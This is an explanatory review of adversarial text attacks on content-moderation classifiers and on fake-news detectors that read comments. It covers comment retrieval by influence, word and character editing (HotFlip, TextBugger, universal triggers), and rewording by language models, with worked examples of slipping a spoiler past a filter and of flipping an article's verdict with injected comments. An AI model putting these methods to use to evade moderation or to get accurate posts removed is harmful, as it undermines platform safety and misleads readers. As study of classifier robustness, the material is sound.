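# Generative versus Retrieval-Based Text Attacks on Content Moderation Systems

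## Moderation classifiers and three ways to make text that fools them

Content moderation means deciding which comments, articles and accounts an online platform removes, labels or leaves alone. On large platforms, software now does most of it. A central part of that software is the moderation classifier, a model that scores a comment, article or account for removal, labelling or review. A text attack is an attempt to change the classifier's verdict with words chosen for that purpose. The attacker can reuse a comment somebody else wrote (retrieval), alter an existing text (editing), or have a language model write a new one (generation). Researchers compare these methods by how often they succeed and by how the resulting text reads, since a comment that fools the software but looks absurd to readers may not stay up long.

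The score usually lies between 0 and 1. Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit and the target of much of this research, gives a comment separate scores for toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and other attributes. The SI Lab's directory entry, *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*, lists 18 languages and over 1,000 partners. The platform picks a threshold *τ* and acts on a comment *c* when its score *f*(*c*) ≥ *τ*. For example, a platform that removes comments at a threshold of 0.80 would remove one that scores 0.83, but would leave it up if the threshold were 0.90.

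Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, raised its thresholds for removing content in 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta explained that it had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those actions may have been mistakes. It also switched off some systems that made too many errors and, in some cases, required several layers of review. Mistakes in the United States fell by half. The higher thresholds make it easier for attackers to keep a rule-breaking comment up, since they don't have to lower its score as much, but harder to get another person's post taken down, since they have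 to raise its score further.

### What platforms run in 2025 and 2026

The oldest moderation tools match new material against a list. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a post for the digital-rights group EFF, traces their development from spam filters and keyword lists to hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint of a file and looks it up among the fingerprints of known banned files. Trained classifiers can also catch material nobody has seen before. In 2017, Facebook described using them against extremist content, and York and McSherry write that the loss of human moderators in the 2020 pandemic made this growing practice permanent. Platforms use both kinds of tool together. Social Media Today reports that TikTok, for example, detects hate speech using image models that pick out emblems and logos, alongside a detector for audio similar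 to earlier material.

The newest component is a large language model that gets the rules in writing. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models with downloadable weights. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train an ordinary classifier on thousands of labelled examples without giving it the policy the labellers followed, so it has to infer the policy from what the flagged examples have in common. A gpt-oss-safeguard model takes both the policy and the content as input and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a one-paragraph policy on posts that discuss cheating and apply it the same day, while an ordinary classifier would need new labels and retraining.

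OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still classify content better than the policy-based model, and that the policy-based model is too slow and costly to run on everything. For some subjects, OpenAI therefore first runs small, fast classifiers tuned to miss very little, and sends only the content they flag to its in-house reasoning model. A text that gets a low score from the small classifiers never reaches the reasoning model, so the small classifiers remain worth attacking however good the reasoning model is.

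Meta has made the same shift in stages. It first trained language models on its Community Standards and used them to remove items from the human review queue when they were very probably harmless. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a move to more advanced models "over the next few years", and by March 2026 the company had begun to deploy them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to use fewer contractors. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta reportedly wanted that share to exceed 90% for certain formats by the end of the year, a Financial Times figure cited in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90%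 of content moderation with AI* (2026).

Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the company's new moderation systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations.

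Published accuracy figures are little help in judging how often harmful text gets past moderation classifiers. In the European Union in the second half of 2025, TikTok's automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, and TikTok says 97.6% of the automated decisions were correct. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the removals behind those numbers include comments for the first time. Meta puts its precision, the share of removals that were right, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. But precision counts only removals, so harmful comments that get past the filter don't lower it, however many there are.

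Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It will not help users migrate, and it cites lower demand for a standalone tool as a reason for the closure. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new usage and higher quotas in February. From January 2027, nobody will be able to rerun a published attack on Perspective against the original target. Exact replication was already doubtful because Google retrained the model without announcing it, so two papers published a few years apart may have attacked different classifiers under the same name.

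### Adversarial texts, access and the success rate

An adversarial text is one chosen or written to make a classifier label it incorrectly. How hard it is to produce one depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access has the classifier's parameters and can calculate, for each word, which change would move the score most. Black-box access, where the parameters are hidden, ranges from being able to submit any text and get an exact score back (as Perspective's users could) to learning nothing before posting.

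*MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020), a paper on training a generator to write attack comments, takes the restrictive end of that range in its black-box tests and assumes that the attacker has no public interface to the target. Such an attacker needs a surrogate, a classifier that the attacker trains or already holds, and attacks it in the hope that the same text will also fool the target. The paper also assumes that surrogate and target share the same training data, which makes the attack easier. It justifies this on the grounds that reliably labelled examples of fake news are scarce and fact-checkers tend to publish them. The assumption would not hold for a platform that trains on its own private removal records.

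An attack is usually measured by its success rate, which depends on which comments are counted. Suppose a film forum bans spoilers, and its classifier catches eight of ten comments that break the rule. An attacker rewrites all ten. Six of the eight that the classifier used to catch get through, and so do the two that it already missed. *CogniDir* (Tong, Gong et al., 2025) counts a success only where the classifier was right before the attack, which gives 6/8, or 75%. Dividing the same six by all ten comments gives 60%. Counting every comment that gets through after the attack gives 8/10, or 80%, but credits the attacker with two comments that needed no attack. If the classifier had missed all ten from the start, this last method would give a success rate of 100% even if the attacker changed nothing.

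Papers also differ in which changes of verdict count as success. Le and colleagues set a target label, so their generator learns to push articles towards "real" or "fake", whichever the attacker wants. Tong and colleagues accept a flip in either direction.

### Filter evasion and comment injection

An attack on a moderation system can have either of two quite different aims. In filter evasion, the attacker tries to get a harmful comment past the classifier that judges it. In comment injection, the attacker posts a comment to change the verdict on something else, typically the article above it.

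On the film forum, a user trying to evade the filter wants to post "The ferryman is her father", which gives away the ending. The classifier scores it 0.91 and the threshold is 0.80, so the attacker needs a text that scores below 0.80 and still gives away the ending. "Lovely photography, slow middle" would pass but doesn't reveal the ending. Editing can produce a text that meets both conditions, perhaps "Let's just say the ferryman turns out to be family", because the attacker starts with the secret and changes only the wording. A language model that knows the secret can also write a new comment that reveals it. Retrieval is much less suited to this task because it works only if an earlier user has already revealed this ending in words that score low, and on the day the film opens nobody has done so.

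Suppose an attacker uses comment injection against a detector that scores an article together with its comments and labels it fake at 0.50 or more. An accurate article headed "Town library to open on Sundays" scores 0.30. The attacker adds "Has anyone confirmed this? I can't find it anywhere else", which a stranger wrote months ago under a story about bus timetables, and the score rises to 0.56. The comment has no harmful meaning to preserve and doesn't need to be about libraries. It only needs to change the verdict, so the attacker can try any comment ever posted on the site.

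GossipCop, one of the datasets that Le and colleagues use, has 116,308 comments on 4,792 articles. In comment injection, the attacker can try all 116,308 comments, whereas an attacker limited to the existing comments on one article would have an average of about 24 to choose from.

Tong and colleagues' definition makes the missing constraint visible. Let *x* be the article, *C* its existing comments and *y* the true label, and suppose that the detector is right, so that *f*(*x*, *C*) = *y*, where *f* now stands for the verdict after the threshold. The attacker adds a set of comments *C*<sub>adv</sub> and succeeds if

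*f*(*x*, *C* ∪ *C*<sub>adv</sub>) ≠ *y*.

This condition does not restrict what the added comments mean. For filter evasion, the corresponding condition would be that *f*(*c*′) < *τ* and that *c*′ conveys the same thing as the original *c*. The second requirement is hard to meet with retrieval.

The meaning of an injected comment still matters, though, because the comment has to avoid notice. Le and colleagues point out that a misspelled or off-topic comment can raise a flag, and a platform may delete it before it has any effect. The remark about confirmation passes under the library story because it would fit almost any story, while "The 14 was late again" would stand out. So an injected comment needs some relevance to its article, which is a looser requirement than carrying a particular message.

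Attacking through comments also has practical advantages. Only the publisher can change an article's title or text, but anyone with an account can comment after publication, and readers forgive slang and abbreviations in a comment that they would notice in a headline. The attack can keep a false article up by making it look real, or get a true one taken down.

### What existing text does the attacker start from?

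In a retrieval attack, the attacker posts an existing comment unchanged. In an editing attack, the attacker changes characters, words or whole phrases in an existing text before posting it. In a generative attack, a language model writes the comment word by word, without a source text. The model usually takes the article under attack as input, but the article doesn't count as a source text because the model comments on it rather than copying or altering it.

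Le and colleagues write the generative case as a probability. For a comment *c* made of words *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>T</sub>, under article *x*,

*p*(*c* | *x*) = ∏<sub>t</sub> *p*(*c*<sub>t</sub> | *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>t−1</sub>; *x*; *z*).

The model generates each word based on the previous words, the article, and *z*, a list of random numbers. A new *z* is drawn for each comment, so the same article can receive different comments.

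A rough calculation shows how much the number of candidates differs between the three methods. Retrieval from GossipCop has at most 116,308. Swapping one or two words in a ten-word comment, with 20 possible substitutes for each, gives 18,200 variants of that comment. A generator with a vocabulary of 10,000 words can produce 10<sup>40</sup> ten-word strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so a generator needs training before it is useful, and it has to learn the fluency that a retrieved comment already has because a person wrote it.

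Full paraphrase is one case near the boundary between editing and generation. A paraphrase may share no words with its source, and these days a language model probably wrote it. It still counts as editing because the attacker starts from a source sentence, such as "The ferryman is her father", and judges the result by whether it keeps that sentence's meaning. But it resembles generated text in how it reads and how hard it is to trace, so a finding about misspelled words may not apply to paraphrase, even though both are forms of editing.

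Filling in a template also counts as editing. Suppose an attacker keeps the frame "I live near the ___ and nobody here has heard about this" and writes in "library" or "station" to suit the article. The frame exists before each attack, and the attacker alters it. Even if the attacker or a language model invented the frame, only the first comment was new, since the later ones are versions of it.

An attack is harder to classify when the model repeats a comment it memorised in training. It counts as generation because the attacker supplied no comment and asked for a new one. But the posted text is identical to something a person wrote, so software that looks for duplicates could catch it just as it would catch a retrieved comment. It is sensible to classify the attack by its procedure and separately count how many outputs are copies. Without that count, readers would credit a generator that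 mostly repeats its training data for good prose that other people wrote.

CogniDir contains another borderline case. Tong and colleagues give a language model a news article and one of its original comments, then tell it to extract the key points, choose a misleading direction, and write a comment in the tone of an ordinary user. This is best treated as generation with an example, because they instruct the model to write an attack comment rather than revise the one supplied. But if an output were just the original comment with a few phrases exchanged, it would count as an edit regardless of the prompt.

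### Fake-news detectors that take comments as input

Comment injection is a better setting than filter evasion for comparing all three methods, because filter evasion offers little useful material for retrieval. Most of the direct comparisons come from comment injection. It targets fake-news detectors that use both an article and the comments under it to predict whether the article is real or fake. Comments can provide evidence, for example when several readers point out that a story's photograph is years old. Detectors that use comments have done well, but anyone with an account can plant false evidence in them.

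Three of these detectors recur in the literature. TextCNN is a general text classifier built on a convolutional network, which slides small filters along runs of neighbouring words and keeps the strongest outputs. CSI uses a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, so the order of the responses can matter. dEFEND adds co-attention, which calculates weights for the article's content and the comments jointly, so a comment closely related to the article can count for more than others. An attacker can exploit this by adding such a comment. If a detector averaged all comments equally, one added to 24 others would contribute 4% of the result, but with learned weights it can contribute much more.

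These detectors may not closely resemble the ones platforms use. Meta's integrity reports for 2025 and early 2026 mention unspecified "additional signals" that improve some classifiers, but describe no system that judges an article by its replies. The detectors are also small and not very accurate. On GossipCop, Le and colleagues measured an accuracy of 68% for TextCNN and 65% for CSI before any attack. About 60% of the articles in that dataset are real, so labeling every article "real" would be about 60% accurate on test articles with the same mix. CSI beats that by about five points, and a detector that weak is much easier to fool than a good one.

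## Retrieval attacks: reusing comments that people wrote

The simplest retrieval attack is CopyCat, which Le and colleagues built as a "trivial attack baseline" to compare with their trained generator. It relies on a fake-news detector having learned from its training data which sorts of comment tend to appear under fake articles and which under real ones.

To make the detector label a new article fake, the attacker first looks for similar articles in the detector's training set. The attacker compares the articles using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of 512 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The attacker then picks a random comment from the similar articles labelled fake and posts it unchanged under the new article. To pass off a fake article as real, the attacker does the same with articles labelled real.

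CopyCat doesn't query the detector, but it also doesn't check whether a copied comment fits the new article. For example, it put "her dad gave her a great smile" under a headline about why Hollywood won't cast Renée Zellweger any more. The encoder had matched the two articles, but a comment on one doesn't necessarily make sense under the other.

Even so, the retrieved comments were useful as starting points for other attacks. Le and colleagues also ran three editing attacks, which succeeded 89% of the time on average when they started from CopyCat's comments, compared with 78% when they started from a comment already under the target article and 75% when they started from its title. This may be partly because the detector had trained on the retrieved comments, under the label the attacker wanted. An attacker who had to use comments from outside the training set would lose that advantage.

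### Choosing comments by their influence

CopyCat picks comments at random, so it can choose one that moves the detector the wrong way. Koren, Underwood and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, measured each comment's effect on the detector before choosing one. They first described the method in a two-page extended abstract, and Koren and colleagues published a full journal article on it in 2025. They preferred real comments because, they reported, synthetic ones can be identified with 99% accuracy. An earlier abstract from the project, *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors*, also mentions that reusing comments takes less computing than training a generator.

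Let *s*(*x*, *C*) be the detector's confidence that article *x* is fake when the comments *C* stand under it. The influence of a comment *c*, measured on the article *x* where somebody originally posted it, is

*I*(*c*) = *s*(*x*, {*c*}) − *s*(*x*, ∅).

A positive value means the comment, on its own, makes the article look more fake. To get a real article labelled fake, the attacker takes comments from fake articles and keeps those with positive influence. To get a fake article labelled real, the attacker takes comments from real articles and keeps those with negative influence. The attacker can then use a threshold *θ* to remove comments whose influence is small in either direction.

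Koren and colleagues choose among the remaining comments by one of two rules. The topic-specific rule picks comments close in theme to the target article. The generic rule picks comments very unlike the article they came from, since such comments probably don't depend on that article. Either rule gives a short list of candidates, from which the attacker adds one comment to the target.

In the earlier example, the accurate article about the library's Sunday opening scores 0.30 and the detector's threshold is 0.50. The attacker sets *θ* at 0.10 and can choose from four comments from fake articles (all the scores are invented).

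| Comment | Fake story it came from | Score without comments | Score with this comment alone | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Has anyone confirmed this? I can't find it anywhere else" | New bus timetable | 0.52 | 0.70 | +0.18 |
| "The library's own website doesn't mention this" | Library to charge for loans | 0.60 | 0.74 | +0.14 |
| "Lovely news, our library deserves it" | Library to get a new wing | 0.63 | 0.52 | −0.11 |
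| "My cousin works there and says it isn't true" | Council to ban bicycles | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 |

The third comment fails the direction test, and the fourth fails the size test. Of the other two, the topic-specific rule picks the one about the library's website, and the generic rule picks the request for confirmation. CopyCat would choose at random between the comments on the two library stories, so half the time it would post "Lovely news" and make the article look more real.

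The fourth comment shows a weakness of the measure. Its story already scored 0.95 without comments, so no comment could have an influence above +0.05. Under the library article, whose score had much more room to rise, the cousin's denial might have been the strongest of the four. A threshold on influence therefore tends to discard comments from articles that already had high scores.

Influence is also only a rough prediction of a comment's effect in its new place. Adding +0.18 to the library article's 0.30 gives 0.48, just short of changing the verdict, but the actual score with the request for confirmation might be 0.56 or 0.41. The prediction is probably least reliable for dEFEND, because its co-attention can give the same comment a lot of weight under one article and little under another. Koren and colleagues found dEFEND harder to fool than RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model that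 they also used as a detector, although both were more than 80% accurate. They attribute the difference to dEFEND's being designed specifically for fake news.

The generic rule also has a problem, because distance from the original article can't distinguish a comment that fits almost any article from one that fits none. "Has anyone confirmed this?" and "Selling two concert tickets, message me" are both far from a story about buses, but only the first would fit under most other articles.

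In nearly all the cases Koren and colleagues tested, both rules matched or beat CopyCat and the generator by Le and colleagues. Topic-specific comments were particularly good at making fake articles look real. In *A New Attack Surface*, Ahmed and Spezzano (2026) nevertheless criticise retrieval for ignoring which features drive the verdict (Spezzano also worked on the influence method). Influence is one number for a whole comment, so it doesn't identify the words that matter. Even if an attacker knew the decisive word, adding it to a retrieved comment would make the attack an edit rather than retrieval.

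### Labels, queries and a finite pool

Both methods need a pool of comments from articles whose labels the attacker knows. The influence method also needs a detector's scores. On GossipCop, measuring the influence of every comment takes one query per comment and one per article without its comments. That makes 121,100 queries, which is a lot to send to someone else's detector. But the attacker can reuse the results for every later target article, whereas trying every comment on just two articles would take more queries. Koren and colleagues also computed influence on surrogates, so the attacker doesn't need to query the target detector, but they still assumed that the attacker has the datasets.

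An attacker can use only a small part of the comment pool. About 40% of GossipCop's articles are fake, so if fake and real articles attract comments at the same rate, an attacker who wants the label "fake" has some 46,000 comments to draw on. If *θ* keeps the most influential 5%, about 2,300 are left, or little more than one per fake article. These may include dozens that suit an article about a popular celebrity but none that suit one about a town library.

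New events are even harder for the attacker, who has only generic comments to use because nobody has commented on the event yet. The attacker could wait for people to write relevant comments, but Koren and colleagues found their attacks more effective on articles without any comments, as they expected, because the detectors are less accurate on those articles. PHEME, the other dataset that Le and colleagues used, covers rumours about nine breaking events. If the data is split randomly into training and test articles, the test won't reveal the difficulty with new events, because most test articles will share their event with articles in the pool. Holding back a whole event would give a fairer test.

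Filters can also catch comments that people wrote. Le and colleagues put a spelling checker in front of the detector and removed any comment with more than one suspicious word. This filter removed about a third of the real comments that CopyCat had selected.

Every retrieved comment also duplicates at least one existing comment, the original. An attacker with many targets creates more duplicates. If an attacker posts three comments under each of 1,000 articles and has 200 strong candidates to choose from, each candidate appears 15 times on average, plus the original. Generic comments are likely to repeat most because they fit many articles.

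### Copy-and-paste campaigns on real platforms

Measurements of real campaigns suggest that duplicate posts can last quite a while, although *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) argues that a platform's anti-spam measures would easily detect automated accounts that post identical text.

Richard, Giordani and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking information manipulation*, studied accounts that Twitter had removed for spreading the Venezuelan government's narratives. They work at VIGINUM, a French government service that investigates foreign information manipulation. After discarding retweets and very short posts, they had 21,071 tweets from the first half of 2021. Of these, 2,159 (about 10%) were near-copies, rewordings or translations of tweets from other accounts in the set, and 177 of the 239 accounts had posted at least one of them.

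Their category "copy-pasta" covers exact duplicates and copies with small changes, such as a new hashtag, an emoji or one different word. Two messages counted as copy-pasta if changing at most 31% of the characters would turn one into the other. The comparison produced 9,381 cases of copy-pasta, 7,887 of translation and 1,047 of rewording. Each case is a pair of tweets, so large groups of matching tweets count disproportionately. For example, fifty identical tweets in Spanish and fifty in English make 2,450 copy-pasta pairs and 2,500 translation pairs, even though they contain only one message and its translation. The figures therefore show that copying was common in this campaign, but not how many different messages it copied.

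Only the exact duplicates would count as retrieval. The campaign was also repeating its own slogans to get them seen, and nothing in the data suggests it chose them for their effect on a classifier.

Scam accounts on YouTube are a closer match to retrieval, since they reuse what strangers have written. Na, Cho and Shin (2023), in *Evolving Bots*, collected comments from 45,322 videos by popular American channels and grouped those with similar meanings. They then checked the suspicious accounts' profiles for links to known scams. They found 1,134 bots that had commented on 14,380 of the videos, almost a third. Some of the bots copied comments word for word and others reworked them, but the study doesn't count the two separately.

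These bots picked their sources by popularity. The comments they imitated had on average 18.4 times as many likes as the average comment in the same section, and had been up for 1.82 days. Close to 45% of them were among the first 20 comments displayed. In about a fifth of cases, the imitation ranked above the original. Someone attacking a fake-news detector would rank comments by influence instead, but the procedure is otherwise much the same. The bots need neither labels nor queries because YouTube displays the likes.

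Six months after Na and colleagues began monitoring 1,134 bots that reused comments, 590 were still active. This suggests that a copied comment can stay up under the same video as the original. It is only weak evidence of how common copying is among scam bots, because the researchers searched for similar comments and would have missed bots that wrote original ones.

Innocent people copy text too, which is part of the difficulty for platforms. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes identical tweets posted after the 2020 US election, in which users announced that they were getting divorced and moving to Pakistan because their partner had voted for Joe Biden. The accounts were not automated. The tweets may have been part of an operation to damage trust in the election, or just a joke that people passed on.

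Timing can help distinguish coordinated accounts from ordinary users. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, a study of campaigns that pose as grassroots movements, looks for pairs of accounts that post the same message within one minute, which ordinary users rarely do. This method detects campaigns whose accounts all post on the same schedule, but it would miss an attacker who copies a single old comment.

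### Can retrieval get a harmful comment past a filter?

The YouTube bots avoided the comment filter by keeping the scam link on their profile pages. Their comments were as harmless as the ones they imitated, so a classifier's score for the comment alone gave no grounds for removing it. In filter evasion, by contrast, the attacker has to find a harmful comment that the filter missed.

Such comments are rare. Suppose the film forum that bans spoilers has an archive of 200,000 comments, 400 of which gave away an ending, and its classifier caught 90% of those. The 40 it missed are spread across all the films the forum has discussed. A classifier that caught 99% would miss only four.

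One advantage for the attacker is that missed comments are easy to recognise. A spoiler that has been on the forum for a year evidently got past the classifier, and anyone can find it without querying it. But the forum may have retrained the classifier since then, perhaps on spoilers that users reported.

Retrieval works better when the harmful message is general. "Everybody dies at the end" would spoil many films, so an attacker could repeatedly reuse one copy that the moderation system missed. The same is true of a sales pitch or an insult that names nobody.

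Moving a comment can also make it harmful. Somebody watching a programme about family history writes "Turns out he's her father", which breaks no rule there. The same words give away the ending when posted under the film about the ferryman. A classifier that scores the text alone must give both comments the same score, so the attacker can search all the harmless comments on the site as well as the few harmful ones that the filter missed. To catch the second comment without removing the first, the classifier would also need input identifying the film the comment is about.

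## Editing attacks: altering text that already exists

An attacker who can't find a comment that works can take one that nearly works and change a few words. Most programs that do this repeatedly find the words that most affect the classifier's score, try replacements, and keep a replacement if it moves the score in the direction the attacker wants and keeps the text close enough to the original.

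Take the film forum's spoiler, "The ferryman is her father", which scores 0.91 against a removal threshold of 0.80. To find the important words, the program deletes each one in turn and queries the classifier again. The importance of a word *w* in a comment *c* is the resulting drop in score:

*d*(*w*) = *f*(*c*) − *f*(*c* without *w*).

Suppose deleting "father" lowers the score to 0.58, deleting "ferryman" lowers it to 0.74, and deleting any of the other three words hardly changes it. The program starts with "father" and tries "dad", "parent" and "brother", which bring the score to 0.86, 0.77 and 0.70. "Brother" lowers the score most but gives away the wrong ending, so the attacker wants a rule that excludes it. "Parent" is then the best choice, and at 0.77 the comment stays up. The attack has used nine queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and three for the replacements.

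The rule is usually a minimum similarity, *S*(*c*, *c*′) ≥ *ε*, where *c*′ is the edited comment and *S* is an automatic measure of how alike two texts are. But texts can score as similar and still differ in meaning. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) point out in *TextBugger* that some sets of word vectors place "worst" and "better" close together because the two words occur in similar sentences. The same could easily happen with "father" and "brother".

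If one replacement isn't enough, the program moves on to the next word. A greedy search keeps only the best version so far, while a beam search keeps several, because a change that looks second-best on its own can work better when combined with another.

Comment injection uses the same loop, but the score is for the article above the comment, and the edit can change the comment's meaning.

### HotFlip, TextBugger and universal triggers

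Le and colleagues compared their generator with three editing attacks published between 2017 and 2019. All three predate language models that can reword a sentence on request, and they now serve mainly as baselines.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, assumed white-box access, which saves the attacker from trying every change. Let *J* be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets the text more wrong. Its gradient gives, for each position and each possible character, an estimate of how the loss would respond. The estimated effect of replacing character *a* with character *b* at one position is

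∂*J*/∂*x*<sup>(b)</sup> − ∂*J*/∂*x*<sup>(a)</sup>,

and the program picks the swap with the largest value. A 200-character comment written in a 70-symbol alphabet has 13,800 possible swaps, and a single gradient calculation ranks them all. The ranking is approximate, because a gradient describes very small changes and a different letter isn't one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that reads news texts character by character and sorts them into four topics. HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even counting only wrong answers given with a confidence of 0.9. Changing one letter can make such a classifier treat a word as a different one. After a single change to "local", the nearest words in the classifier's internal representation were "moral" and "coral".

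Replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original word and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under those limits, they produced only 41 successful edits of film reviews, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. This test used a different classifier and allowed only one or two changes, so the limit on meaning may not explain the whole gap.

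TextBugger also works without the classifier's parameters. It picks out the sentences that contribute most to the verdict, then uses the deletion test above. For each important word, it tries four changes to the spelling or spacing and one replacement with a near-synonym, and keeps the most effective. Misspelling worked well in 2018 because many classifiers had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same unknown word, while a human reader could still recognise the misspelled word. The program stops working on a text once the edited version's similarity to the original drops to 0.8.

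The white-box version of Li and colleagues' TextBugger attack changed about a tenth of the words in toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments and succeeded between 82.5% and 94.8% of the time, depending on the classifier. Changing a tenth of the words at random succeeded at most 1.4% of the time, so the choice of words matters a great deal. TextBugger succeeded 60.1% of the time against the version of Perspective available then. Spelling checkers undo many of TextBugger's edits, but few of its near-synonym substitutions.

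HotFlip and TextBugger have to start again for each new text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead looked for one phrase that would work on every text. They began with a placeholder such as "the the the", put it in front of a batch of texts, and used HotFlip's gradient method to replace its words until the phrase *t* minimised the average loss for the label *ỹ* that the attacker wants:

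min<sub>t</sub> E<sub>c</sub>[*L*(*ỹ*, *f*(*t*; *c*))].

Wallace and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by adding a three-word trigger. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. They excluded words that express an opinion from their search, which could otherwise have picked a word like "amazing" to make a bad review look good. Finding a trigger requires white-box access to some classifier, but using it doesn't, so thousands of people can paste a trigger that one person found.

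But a moderator who notices the phrase once can search for every other comment that contains it. The early triggers also looked unnatural because they were strings of unrelated words. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that look natural to people, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) pursues the same goal, again on sentiment analysis.

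For their comparison, Le and colleagues gave all three editors the comments that CopyCat had retrieved. In "her dad gave her a great smile", HotFlip changed "gave" to "got", TextBugger put a space inside "gave", and the trigger attack added "edit season edit" at the front. The researchers had restricted the triggers to a set of 30 words typical of the article's topic, so the phrase varied by topic and the attack was less universal than the original method.

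### How often an edit changes the meaning

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, write that editing attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time against modern classifiers while preserving the text's meaning. Whether the meaning survives depends a lot on the kind of edit. Li and colleagues asked people to label texts that TextBugger had altered, mostly by misspelling, and 94.9% of the answers matched the original label, compared with 95.5% for unaltered texts.

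Replacing words does more damage. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people film and business reviews altered by nine word-level editing attacks. The readers gave 28% of the altered reviews a different label from the original. They disagreed with the label on 11% of the unaltered reviews too, so the editing probably accounts for about 17 points of the 28. Readers disagreed with the original label on 45% of the texts from the two worst attacks, but on only 12.5% from the best. They judged 60% of the altered reviews to be the work of a computer.

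In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with toxic comments. They ran 25 versions of editing attacks, including TextBugger, on comments from Wikipedia and Twitter and collected 936,742 edited texts. Almost half were duplicates. In a sample of 200, people judged 88.5% still toxic and 79.6% natural. A classifier would be right to pass the remaining 11.5% as harmless, but an automatic count would record each pass as a successful attack. After removing duplicates and texts that were ungrammatical, unnatural or no longer toxic, Zhu and colleagues kept 264,672, or 28%.

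Success rates on toxicity classifiers can mislead for another reason too. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, used a white-box editor that nudges the numerical representation of each word in the direction that increases the loss, then substitutes the nearest real words. They attacked two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training each to detect toxicity. On Jigsaw, a dataset of Wikipedia comments, the attack succeeded on 67.9% of texts against BERT and 32.6% against RoBERTa. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the rates were 69.1% and 60.8%. (Their far more alarming figure, an accuracy of almost zero under attack, seems to come from testing the classifiers only on edits that had already fooled them.)

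These rates count changes in both directions, and only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic. The attack on BERT changed 5,026 verdicts (67.9%), and at least 4,443 of those, or 88%, were for harmless comments that it made BERT label toxic. The 67.9% is therefore a poor measure of filter evasion. The ToxiGen result is more informative because about half of the 7,400 test texts were toxic. The attack succeeded on 5,116 of them against BERT, so it got at least about 1,400 of the roughly 3,700 toxic texts (38%) past the classifier, and possibly many more.

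### Rewording by a language model

Deleting words one by one to see which matter takes many queries, and a platform would probably block an account that submitted hundreds of versions of the same post. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024; EMNLP 2025) therefore limits the attacker to 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day.

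The TREPAT method first splits a text into sentences or long phrases and has a language model reword each one. It then compares each rewording with the original and separates out the individual changes. It usually avoids submitting the whole rewording, since that would change more than necessary. For example, the model turned "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". This contains three changes: "surge in" for "rise of", "has caused" for "is resulting in", and "unease" for "discontent".

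Three possible changes can make seven edited sentences, few enough to try them all, but thirty changes, which a news article could easily have, can make more than a billion. TREPAT therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the five versions that have lowered the classifier's confidence most and adds further changes to those. If it runs out of changes, the language model rewords the best version so far and the search continues. TREPAT also discards any change that would replace more than a third of the text.

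Przybyła and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with four classifiers for each. The table shows the share of BERT's verdicts that each attack changed within 50 queries. BERT-ATTACK is an older editing attack that ranks words by deleting them, then replaces them one at a time with words from a language model. The last column is for a simpler version of TREPAT that submits the rewordings whole.

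| Task | Average length in words | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, separate changes | TREPAT, whole rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

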